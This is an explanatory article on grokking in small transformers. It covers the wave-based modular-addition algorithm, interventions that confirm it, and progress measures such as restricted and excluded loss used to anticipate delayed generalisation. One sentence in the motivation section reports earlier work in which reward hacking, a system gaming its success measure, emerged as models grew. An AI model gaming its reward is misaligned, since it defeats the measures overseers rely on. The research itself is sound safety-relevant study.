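# Predicting when a neural network will generalise from knowledge of its internal circuits

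## What is grokking, and what would count as predicting it?

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training examples almost perfectly early on, gets most new examples wrong for a long time afterwards, and then quite abruptly begins to get them right. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in small networks they had trained at OpenAI to fill in tables of arithmetic. Other researchers have examined the internals of some of these networks and worked out the algorithm that produces the correct answers. Their work raised the question of whether someone who knows what to look for inside a network can predict the late improvement before it happens.

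### Training, loss and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, researchers show it examples whose answers they know and compute a loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. In the experiments below, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the right answer, averaged over the examples. An optimiser then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Each change is a training step, and an epoch is one pass through all the training examples. If the optimiser uses the whole training set for every step, each step is one epoch.

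Researchers also hold back a test set, which they don't use to train the network. Training loss and accuracy measure how well the network fits the training examples, while test loss and accuracy measure how well it handles new ones. A network that memorises each training answer separately can do well on the training set and badly on the test set.

Accuracy is a coarser measure than loss because it counts only whether the top-ranked answer is correct. Training loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, for example as the probability of the right answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep moving long after the network gets every training answer right, which makes a late change possible.

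Weight decay also changes the weights, shrinking all of them towards zero at every step, whatever the examples are. With a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each weight loses a thousandth of its value per step, so a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would halve in about 700 steps. Weights stay large only if they help lower the loss. The usual measure of their overall size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

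### Inside a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small network on addition modulo 113 with the settings just given. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

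Their network was a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It reads three symbols (the two numbers and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. An embedding turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers and adds a second list that marks the symbol's position. The input treats the numbers only as labels, with nothing to show that 5 follows 4, so the network has to learn any arithmetic structure during training.

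Attention comes next, and it is the only stage that moves information between positions. Each of four attention heads scores how strongly the equals sign should draw on each symbol, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses those proportions to add information from the two numbers to the list at the equals sign. Each neuron in a layer of 512 then computes a weighted sum of the entries in that list and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The layer adds a weighted mix of these outputs back to the list. Finally, the unembedding converts the list into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the network gives the answer with the highest probability.

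*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes this running list as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to. Because the contributions are added together, researchers can separate them and ask what each one does. The survey defines a circuit as a set of components, and the connections between them, that together carry out some computation. In the addition network, one circuit turns the two numbers into waves and combines the waves to produce the sum of the numbers. It is a generalising circuit, meaning that it implements a rule valid for unseen inputs. Other parts of the network, called the memorising component, store answers to individual training pairs.

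### The long plateau

Nanda and colleagues ran this set-up with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). In all five runs, the network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands more epochs (the plateau), then climbed to nearly 100% at around epoch 10,000.

The best-known run of Power and colleagues was more extreme. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach the same level. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for this run to show how late generalisation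 can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other adjustments.

They also found that networks took longer to generalise when trained on less data. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the data in the training set, each percentage point less raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Compounded from 30% down to 25%, that multiplies the time by between five and eight. On some tasks, no network generalised within the training budget. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this was true even with 95% of the table in the training set.

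The last case is hard to recognise during training. Nanda and colleagues saw it on modular addition, where the network memorised the training pairs and its test performance then stayed flat. This happened when they cut the training set to 10% or 20% of the pairs, and again when they kept 30% but removed weight decay. The runs with less data memorised at about the same rate as the ones that later generalised, so the training curves did not show which runs would generalise. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to grok, or may never generalise.

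Saying that a network "never" generalises always means that it did not generalise within the training budget. Nanda and colleagues stopped at 40,000 epochs. Anyone who stopped Power and colleagues' division run at step 40,000 would have recorded it as a failure to generalise.

### Why anyone wants a forecast

The interest comes largely from people who worry about much bigger systems. Barez and colleagues argue that abrupt changes weaken safety testing, because if a hazardous capability can appear after a little more training, a clean result on a checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) offers limited assurance about the finished model. Nanda and colleagues, who had a similar concern, cite earlier work in which reward hacking, where a system games its measure of success, emerged when the system's parameter count rose by as little as 30%.

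Grokking is a convenient setting for practising prediction because the networks are small, a single graphics processor can train them, and researchers can repeat the jump at will. Researchers disagree about how much carries over to realistic settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class grokking as an edge case of no practical concern in training frontier models. It appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets, it tends to weaken as the dataset grows, and attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, had left open whether more complex models also generalise suddenly after longer training. Barez and colleagues, writing later, say that general-purpose language models have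 shown conceptually similar behaviour, though they too place nearly all clear cases in closed domains such as arithmetic.

So a method that predicts grokking may not work on language models. Failing to predict grokking would be more informative, because researchers understand the mechanism of these networks best.

### Whether, which and when

"Predicting grokking" can mean three things, and papers do not always distinguish them. The first is predicting whether a network will generalise at all, given its data and settings. The second is predicting which solution it will reach, since two networks with the same test accuracy can compute their answers differently and may give different answers on inputs unlike those in the test set. The third is predicting when it will generalise, as a training step with a margin of error.

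Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Nanda and colleagues trained networks from five random seeds. All five generalised and learned versions of the same wave-based algorithm, but the jump came at a different time in each. Someone who knew in advance that every network would generalise, and by what method, would still have had to guess when. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the transition would happen.

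Answers also differ in how much they rely on hindsight. The weakest kind is a reconstruction, in which researchers work out the circuit in the finished network, then go back through the saved checkpoints to see how early it began to grow. Progress measures, which track a mechanism's growth more smoothly than accuracy does, typically come about this way. A reconstruction can explain the jump very well, but it may use facts that nobody has during the plateau, such as exactly which waves the finished network will rely on.

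Detection identifies the change while it is under way, using only the information available at the time. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, calls this a nowcast. It can still be useful, for instance when nobody has a good test for the behaviour itself. A forecaster has to commit earlier, by fixing a rule and applying it to a run whose outcome is still unknown, and can turn out to be wrong.

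On a plot, a reconstruction made after the fact is easy to confuse with a prediction. A curve that starts to climb at epoch 3,000, in a run that groks at epoch 10,000, appears to give 7,000 epochs of warning. It is a reconstruction if the researcher decided what counted as "starting to climb" after seeing the whole curve. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way.

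### What an early warning has to show

To score a warning of grokking, we must first define when grokking happens. The grokking time is the step at which test accuracy first passes a stated threshold, which researchers set differently. Power and colleagues used 99% for their timing curves. Xu requires 98% on three consecutive evaluations, because accuracy can repeatedly cross the threshold at high learning rates. Howe requires an absolute threshold and rejects one defined as a fraction of a run's best score, because a single outlier late in training can shift that score.

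Lead time is the amount of training between the alarm and the event. If test accuracy passes the threshold at epoch 10,000, an alarm at epoch 6,000 has a lead of 4,000 epochs. An alarm at epoch 9,950 has a lead of only 50, which gives almost no warning. In Howe's scheme, an alarm after the event scores zero, and a run that generalises without an alarm counts as a miss.

A signal that goes off in every run can easily give long lead times, so a useful signal must also stay quiet when the capability is not going to appear. Howe defines the false-alarm rate as the share of negative runs, those in which the capability does not appear during training, that set off the alarm. He separates these runs by cause. Some would have succeeded with more training, so an alarm there may be reasonable. In others, the network has settled into the wrong structure. Researchers can also create negative runs deliberately,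 for example by removing from the data whatever the capability needs. Slow and blocked runs can be hard to tell apart from the outside, and the 10% runs of Nanda and colleagues could be either, but deliberately created negatives avoid this ambiguity.

Howe caps the false-alarm rate at 5% and asks for at least five negative runs on each side of every split between the data used to tune a rule and the data used to test it. Five runs are too few to confirm that a rule meets the cap. A signal that wrongly goes off on 45% of blocked runs would still give no false alarms in five such runs about one time in twenty. Establishing a rate below 5% with the usual 95% confidence would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

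A more sensitive trigger gives more lead time but also more false alarms. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) studies a different event, the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, and treats this trade-off as a separate problem from finding a predictive signal. The right balance depends on how harmful a needless interruption is compared with a missed change.

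Finally, a signal that takes months of reverse engineering should predict better than one that takes none. Training loss is the obvious baseline. Howe explains that comparing signals on correlation alone can mislead, because a rule may rank runs correctly from earliest to latest just by detecting each change as it happens. He therefore reports both how well a rule ranks runs and how much lead time it gives. Weight norm is another easily measured baseline. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on early detection of grokking, dismisses it because the norm usually shifts at or after the transition. That seems too quick, because in the main run of Nanda and colleagues the sum of squared weights was already falling during the plateau.

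The simplest way to predict when a network will generalise is to watch a few runs with the same settings and guess a similar time, such as "around epoch 10,000", without looking inside the network. A circuit measure has to improve on that guess by identifying which seeds will generalise earlier and which later.

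## What algorithm does a small transformer learn for modular addition?

Researchers need to know what a circuit computes before they can follow its growth during training. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for their addition network from its weights and activations at the end of training. The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds numbers by laying lengths end to end. A sum above 112 would run off the end of a slide rule, but on a circle it wraps round to the correct remainder.

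Nanda and colleagues call the method Fourier multiplication. They found the circles using the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network combines two angles by multiplying their sines and cosines.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

On the slowest circle, one full turn stands for 113, and the number a sits a/113 of the way round. The network also uses circles on which the numbers go round k times instead of once, where k is called the frequency. In radians, where a full turn is 2π, the angle of a is wa, with w = 2πk/113. The frequency can be any whole number, because adding 113 to a then adds exactly k full turns and leaves the point where it was. Only 56 frequencies are different, since those from 57 to 112 repeat the waves of those from 1 to 56.

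For each frequency w that the network uses, the embedding first maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for b.

Attention and the neurons then combine the two points into the point for a + b, using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

(Where Nanda and colleagues first print the cosine identity, the leading term reads cos(wa)cos(wa). This is a slip, and they give the correct form later.)

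Finally, the output weights compare this point with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For a given candidate c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and do this step using only weighted sums. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other candidate. The network adds up each candidate's scores across all its frequencies, and the totals are the logits.

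The middle step is difficult because it needs products, and most of a transformer only adds. Nanda and colleagues trace some of the products to attention. The share of its attention that a head gives to the first number, a, is close to 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave at a and the same wave at b. The head multiplies the information it moves by this share. That information is also made of waves, so the result includes products of waves. Two of the four heads do this, at one frequency each. The other two mostly strengthen the embedding, which Nanda and colleagues suspect is needed because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

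Neurons can turn sums into products. Squaring a sum does this, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², and the bend in a neuron's response at zero has a similar effect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a simpler network that had no attention and was trained on addition modulo 23. After training, they replaced the neurons' response with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, which treat x and −x alike, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³, which change sign when x does.

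### A worked example modulo 7

Suppose the network has to add 3 and 5 modulo 7. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. A full turn represents 7, so at frequency 1 the number 3 is at 154.3° and the number 5 is at 257.1°. The two angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the angle for the number 1.

The network works with coordinates instead of angles. For 3, the cosine is −0.901 and the sine is 0.434. For 5, they are −0.223 and −0.975. The cosine identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), or about 0.62, and the sine identity gives about 0.78, which are the coordinates of the number 1.

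The output step then scores all seven candidates. Candidates equally far from the right answer on either side get the same score, so they share a row here:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | 1 and 2 added | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
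| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores about 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. The margin grows to about 1.60 with frequencies 1 and 2, and to 3.5 with all three. Each frequency gives a different pair of wrong answers a score of 0.62, so only the right answer scores well at all three.

One frequency is enough to rank the right answer first. Extra frequencies make the network more confident, which lowers the loss. If these scores were the logits, the probability of the right answer would be 31% with one frequency, 59% with two and 85% with three. A network could also become more confident by multiplying a single wave by a large number, but that takes large weights, which weight decay shrinks.

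### Why several frequencies help more when the modulus is 113

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers are much closer to the right one. At frequency 1, the right answer's neighbours score 0.998, only 0.0015 below it. Using a single higher frequency does not widen this margin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of a frequency-2 wave that peaks at the right answer, 13. It peaks again half-way round the circle, at 69.5. No candidate falls exactly there, but 69 and 70 both score 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency has two wrong answers with this score, so the margin is always 0.0015.

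Nanda and colleagues show how combining frequencies helps their main network separate the right answer from wrong ones. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A candidate 8 places away scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves leaves it far below the right answer. A candidate 16 places away scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but about −0.65 at frequency 52. The network also uses frequencies 41 and 42. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest candidate about 2.59, a margin of 2.41. A single wave would have to be more than 1,500 times as tall to give the same margin.

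So a network can use a handful of frequencies instead of all 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows more generally that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus n.

### The evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues first used a Fourier transform to split the embedding into 56 frequencies. The trained embedding had substantial weight at only six, whereas a table of random numbers would have some weight at all 56. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called its key frequencies.

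They then followed the key frequencies through the network. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the total size. Along each of these ten directions, the neurons' outputs closely match the angle-sum identities. For frequency 14, for example, the two largest terms in the cosine direction are 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires two terms of equal size and opposite sign.

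Most neurons also specialise in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a degree-2 polynomial in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Each of these neurons affects the logits almost only at its own frequency.

The broadest check covers all of the roughly 1.44 million logits, 113 for each of the 12,769 input pairs. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), one for each key frequency w and each with a fitted coefficient, explains 95% of their variance.

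A good fit could still describe patterns that the network doesn't use, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss again:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten sine and cosine directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
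| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five fitted cosine terms | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Everything outside those frequencies was therefore slightly harmful on balance, although removing it makes no practical difference to accuracy because the network was already almost certain of every answer. Removing the ten directions raised the loss above 4.73, the loss of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability. When Nanda and colleagues removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits in turn, the loss rose markedly for each of the five key frequencies and for none of the others.

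The same tests gave similar results for networks trained with the other four random seeds. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which mostly differed between networks. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and keeping only those frequencies lowered it in all four networks.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, repeated the test with a stricter control, in networks without attention trained on addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. Keeping only the six strongest frequencies in the input weights gave a test accuracy of 86%, against 40% for six chosen at random. Accuracy was 19% after removing the six strongest and 62% after removing six at random. The contrast is clear, but less sharp than in the transformer, because these networks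 use more of the available frequencies.

Some networks do not depend on every one of their frequencies. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found Fourier multiplication in recurrent networks, which take their inputs one after another. Those networks still worked when he removed any single frequency and failed badly only when he removed several.

The share of variance explained, 95% in the main transformer, is also an imperfect guide to which algorithm a network uses. In the networks of Sager and colleagues, the cosine terms explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, yet on their own they gave the right answer for every held-out pair. One of Nanda and colleagues' transformers, trained on 80% of the pairs, reached almost perfect test accuracy with a fit of only 64%. A network can therefore run the algorithm even when much of the variation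 in its logits is unrelated to it. A different algorithm can also produce a good fit. When Sager and colleagues constructed artificial logits from another known algorithm for the same task, the cosine terms still explained 81% of their variance. The main transformer's 95% is well above that, but a figure of 64% couldn't by itself establish which algorithm a network uses.

For the main network, the interventions are strong evidence that the key-frequency circuit produces the right answers, because the circuit is enough by itself and the network fails without it. But they test a finished network, so they don't show when the circuit formed. The algorithm also doesn't determine the circuit's size. Sager and colleagues got the same Fourier computation to occupy the equivalent of 154 or 254 neurons in a layer of 256 by changing how training distributes updates among the neurons.

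### Why training might favour this solution

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates the reverse question of which circuit a trained network runs from the forward question of why training produces that circuit. Reverse engineering answers the first. A network can solve modular addition with waves, but training need not find that solution. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) includes a construction that gets every pair right with weights that are not concentrated on a few frequencies.

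The same paper has a theorem about networks with a single layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input, where p is the modulus. Among weights of a given overall size, the ones that give the right answer the largest margin over the other answers are built from waves. This suggests why weight decay might push a network towards the Fourier solution, which achieves a larger margin with small weights. But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, point out that the theorem describes the largest-margin solution, not when its structure forms. The theorem also measures the size of the weights differently from ordinary weight decay, and its solution uses every frequency, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five.

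Wang and colleagues start from the data instead. In the addition table, raising a by 1 moves every answer up by 1, so each row is a shifted copy of the one before. Shifting a wave moves its peaks but doesn't change its frequency. Wang and colleagues show that this makes the early updates act on each frequency almost separately while the weights are small.

They then analyse how a wave grows inside one neuron, which has one list of weights for a, one for b and one for the output. At first, each list contains a little of every frequency. A wave in one list grows at a rate proportional to the product of its sizes in the other two, while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to its own size. If a wave is twice as large in all three lists, it grows four times as fast but decays only twice as fast. Waves that start out large enough therefore grow faster and faster, while weak ones die out.

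To test this, Wang and colleagues simulated the simplified equations and trained a real network of 50 neurons from the same starting weights, both on the full table modulo 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. For XOR, an operation on the binary digits of two numbers, the method predicts a different family of patterns, made of steps between +1 and −1, and the trained weights developed these patterns. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

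Other theoretical work on two-layer networks also derives the waves from training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the network learns its frequencies one after another. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, from a random start, every neuron settles on a single frequency with probability one. The proof is for neurons that square their input, and it covers modular addition and other operations with a similar structure, such as combining permutations.

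The result of training depends on the set-up. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, trained a single neuron of the kind in Nanda and colleagues' transformer without weight decay. With positive probability, a random start leads the neuron to switch off permanently with its weights spread evenly over all frequencies. Training on modular addition therefore doesn't always drive a neuron to a single frequency. This doesn't show that a whole network would miss the Fourier solution, since one neuron can't learn the addition table by itself.

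The proof about single-frequency neurons also assumes training on the complete addition table. That leaves no held-out pairs, so there is no plateau in held-out accuracy. The theorem helps explain why waves appear, but it doesn't cover the long delay that makes grokking hard to predict.

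## How is a known algorithm turned into a measure of progress during training?

Once researchers know which algorithm a trained network runs, they can measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. This requires a measure that changes while test accuracy stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that such measures exist. They found one by analysing the mathematics of training, without reverse engineering a trained network.

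### Hidden progress on a task with no partial credit

Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity. Each input is a random string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Finding a partly correct set doesn't help narrow these down, because the product of any wrong set matches the right answer exactly half the time, even if two of its three bits are correct.

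In most of the experiments, every example was new, so the network had nothing to memorise, and training and test accuracy both stayed at chance before rising sharply. Grokking also occurred when the network was trained on a small fixed dataset with weight decay.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that training finds the right bits by randomly changing the weights, although it looks that way from the outside. None of a million runs succeeded near the start of training, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed early. The time a network took to succeed also depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which random examples it then saw.

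Their theory explains how, using a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. The neuron can't compute the parity, but its average update differs between relevant and irrelevant bits. The update to the weight on bit i depends on how well the right answer, multiplied by bit i, correlates with a majority vote of all the bits. This product contains k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because bit i cancels out, and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter product. With five bits of which two matter, the correlations are 3/8 and −1/8, so training pushes the relevant weights up three times as hard as it pushes the others down. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, because these correlations correspond, for strings of bits, to the sizes of waves in an ordinary Fourier transform.

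The push can be tiny compared with the noise from random examples, but it always points the same way. Its total after t steps therefore grows in proportion to t, while the total noise grows only in proportion to the square root of t. If the noise in one step is 100 times as large as the push, the two totals are about equal after 10,000 steps.

This suggested a simple measure, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits are relevant. In the experiments it grew while loss and accuracy looked flat, and its growth was clearly distinguishable from random wandering. The loss began to fall noticeably only once the weights on the relevant bits had outgrown all the others. For an idealised network with k of at least 3, Barak and colleagues proved that the error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time before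 the network succeeds.

In very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, however, the error fell steadily from the start, without the plateau.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict the time left until success. They point out that this definition is easy to satisfy. If a program tries all 19,600 sets of bits in a fixed order, the number tried so far is a progress measure, even though the program learns nothing on the way. Nanda and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the quantity should precede the change, be causally linked to it and vary more smoothly. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires only that some rule applied to the quantity can tell whether the phenomenon is occurring. Test accuracy would qualify, so this definition covers detection but doesn't require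 advance warning.

### Restricted loss and excluded loss

To measure progress on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues took two of the interventions they had used to check the algorithm and applied similar versions at checkpoints throughout training. One keeps only the key frequencies in the logits, and the other removes them.

The calculation starts by running a checkpoint on all 12,769 input pairs, which gives 12,769 logits for each candidate answer. Arranging these logits in a square grid, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b, makes patterns in a and b visible. Balcells (2024), who worked through the method as an exercise in *Grokking Modular Addition*, singles out this rearrangement as a conceptual leap he found hard.

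A two-dimensional Fourier transform then rewrites the grid as a sum of 12,769 patterns, each the product of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* (counting a constant as a wave). For a key frequency *w*, the angle-sum identities use four of these patterns: cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*), sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) and cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The main network has five key frequencies, so the identities use 20 patterns in total.

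**Restricted loss** is the loss after setting everything to zero except those 20 patterns and the constant. It measures how well the network would do if it had only the generalising circuit, and it falls as the circuit improves.

**Excluded loss** is the loss after removing only the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues compute it on just the training pairs, where both the circuit and the memorising component can produce the right answer, so ordinary training loss can't distinguish between them. If the network still does well without the key frequencies, it is relying on memorisation. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

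Both measures assume that the Fourier transform separates the circuit from the memorising component. The circuit consists of a few waves, so nearly all of it falls within the key patterns. A memorised answer is more like a single spike in the grid, which contains a little of every pattern. If only one entry is non-zero, the 20 key patterns hold 20/12,769 of the spike's squared size, or about 0.16%, so removing them barely changes the spike. Real memorising components need not consist of isolated spikes, so this remains an assumption to check against the training run.

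Nanda and colleagues also tracked two simpler quantities. The first is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a total is shared out. They applied it to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and in the map from neurons to logits. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong, and about 0.91 if only five frequencies are present and they are equally strong. The second is the sum of squared weights (the square of the weight norm).

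### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a network chooses between three answers, and the first is right. The circuit gives the scores (2, 0, 0). On a pair the network has never seen, the memorising component happens to add (0, 4, 0), so the total is (2, 4, 0). The network picks the second answer, and its loss is about 2.14. Restricted loss leaves out the memorising component, so it is calculated from (2, 0, 0) alone. The right answer then has the highest score, and the loss is about 0.24.

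On a training pair, the memorising component adds (4, 0, 0) to the scores, which favours the right answer. Excluded loss leaves out the circuit instead. The remaining scores still give the right answer, with a loss of about 0.04. Once the memorising component has gone, removing the circuit leaves (0, 0, 0), so the network can only guess among the three answers, and excluded loss rises to ln 3, or about 1.10.

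The table extends the example to a gradual change, in which the circuit strengthens from 0 to 6 while the memorising component weakens from 6 to 0, so their combined score on the training pair stays the same throughout.

| Circuit | Memorising component | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on the unseen pair | Answer to the unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.10 | 6.00 | wrong |
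| 2 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 2.14 | wrong |
| 4 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.14 | right |
| 6 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | right |

Training loss does not reveal the circuit's growth. The model's answer to the unseen pair changes only once, when the circuit becomes stronger than the memorising component, but restricted and excluded loss change at every stage.

### The three phases of the main run

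Nanda and colleagues used the measures to divide their main training run into three phases:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | fairly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

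During memorisation, training loss and excluded loss both fall, so the network is learning the training pairs without using the frequencies it will later depend on. This supports the assumption behind the measures, since removing the key frequencies from a network that has only memorised leaves its performance on the training pairs largely intact.

In the second phase, training and test loss both look flat, but the network is changing how it gets the training pairs right. Excluded loss, which measures how badly the network does on these pairs without the key frequencies, keeps rising. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly, which Nanda and colleagues take as a sign that weight decay is driving the change. They also fitted one cosine wave per key frequency to the logits at each checkpoint, and found that the coefficients grew gradually.

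The sum of squared weights drops more steeply in the cleanup phase, as weight decay removes what is left of the memorising component. In saved data from a run with the same set-up, Balcells found that test loss began to drop shortly before epoch 10,000 and fell below 0.000001 around epoch 14,000. Training loss had reached that level just after epoch 1,000.

Excluded loss shows that the network starts to lose its memorised answers while it is still building the circuit, although the names of the phases suggest that this happens afterwards. The loss rises during circuit formation, which could not happen unless the rest of the network were already getting worse at the training pairs. In the comments on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same research, Nanda suggests that the network weakens its memorising weights while it strengthens the circuit,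 but adds that he hasn't looked closely enough to be confident.

The other four seeds went through the same phases, though the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. They show only one seed for that comparison.

### Why accuracy jumps after the circuit has formed

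Late in the plateau, the network contains a circuit that could answer unseen pairs correctly, but the memorising component still outweighs it. Nanda and colleagues showed this by measuring accuracy with only the key frequencies kept. This restricted accuracy rose before the whole network's accuracy did, so the network had learned to generalise before it removed the interfering noise.

Part of the jump comes from accuracy being an all-or-nothing score. Barez and colleagues discuss the argument that many sudden gains in AI systems are artefacts of such scores and disappear under a smoother one. That can't fully explain the jump here, because test loss is a smooth score and it also stays high for thousands of epochs before dropping suddenly. In the three-answer example, however, the loss on the unseen pair is already falling well before the answer changes. The handover in the real network must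 therefore speed up towards the end.

The likely reason is that weight decay can't remove the memorising component while it still helps keep training loss low. Under the main run's settings, a weight that did nothing to lower the loss would shrink about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. The memorising weights lasted much longer than such a weight would, so they must have been helping. As the circuit takes over fitting the training pairs, the memorising weights help less and weight decay can shrink them more easily. Over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup, it could shrink a useless weight about 100-fold.

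Nanda and colleagues speculate that circuit formation also speeds itself up. Each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts work, so improving one part increases the benefit of improving the rest.

A simpler network shows the same pattern more directly. Pearce and colleagues, writing for Google's PAIR research group, describe a task in which some input digits are distractions. Most of the network's weights move smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, but test loss drops sharply only when weight decay removes the last weights attached to the distracting digits. Training loss rises slightly just beforehand, because weight decay shrinks the weights even though this makes the network's probabilities slightly less accurate.

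### The hindsight problem

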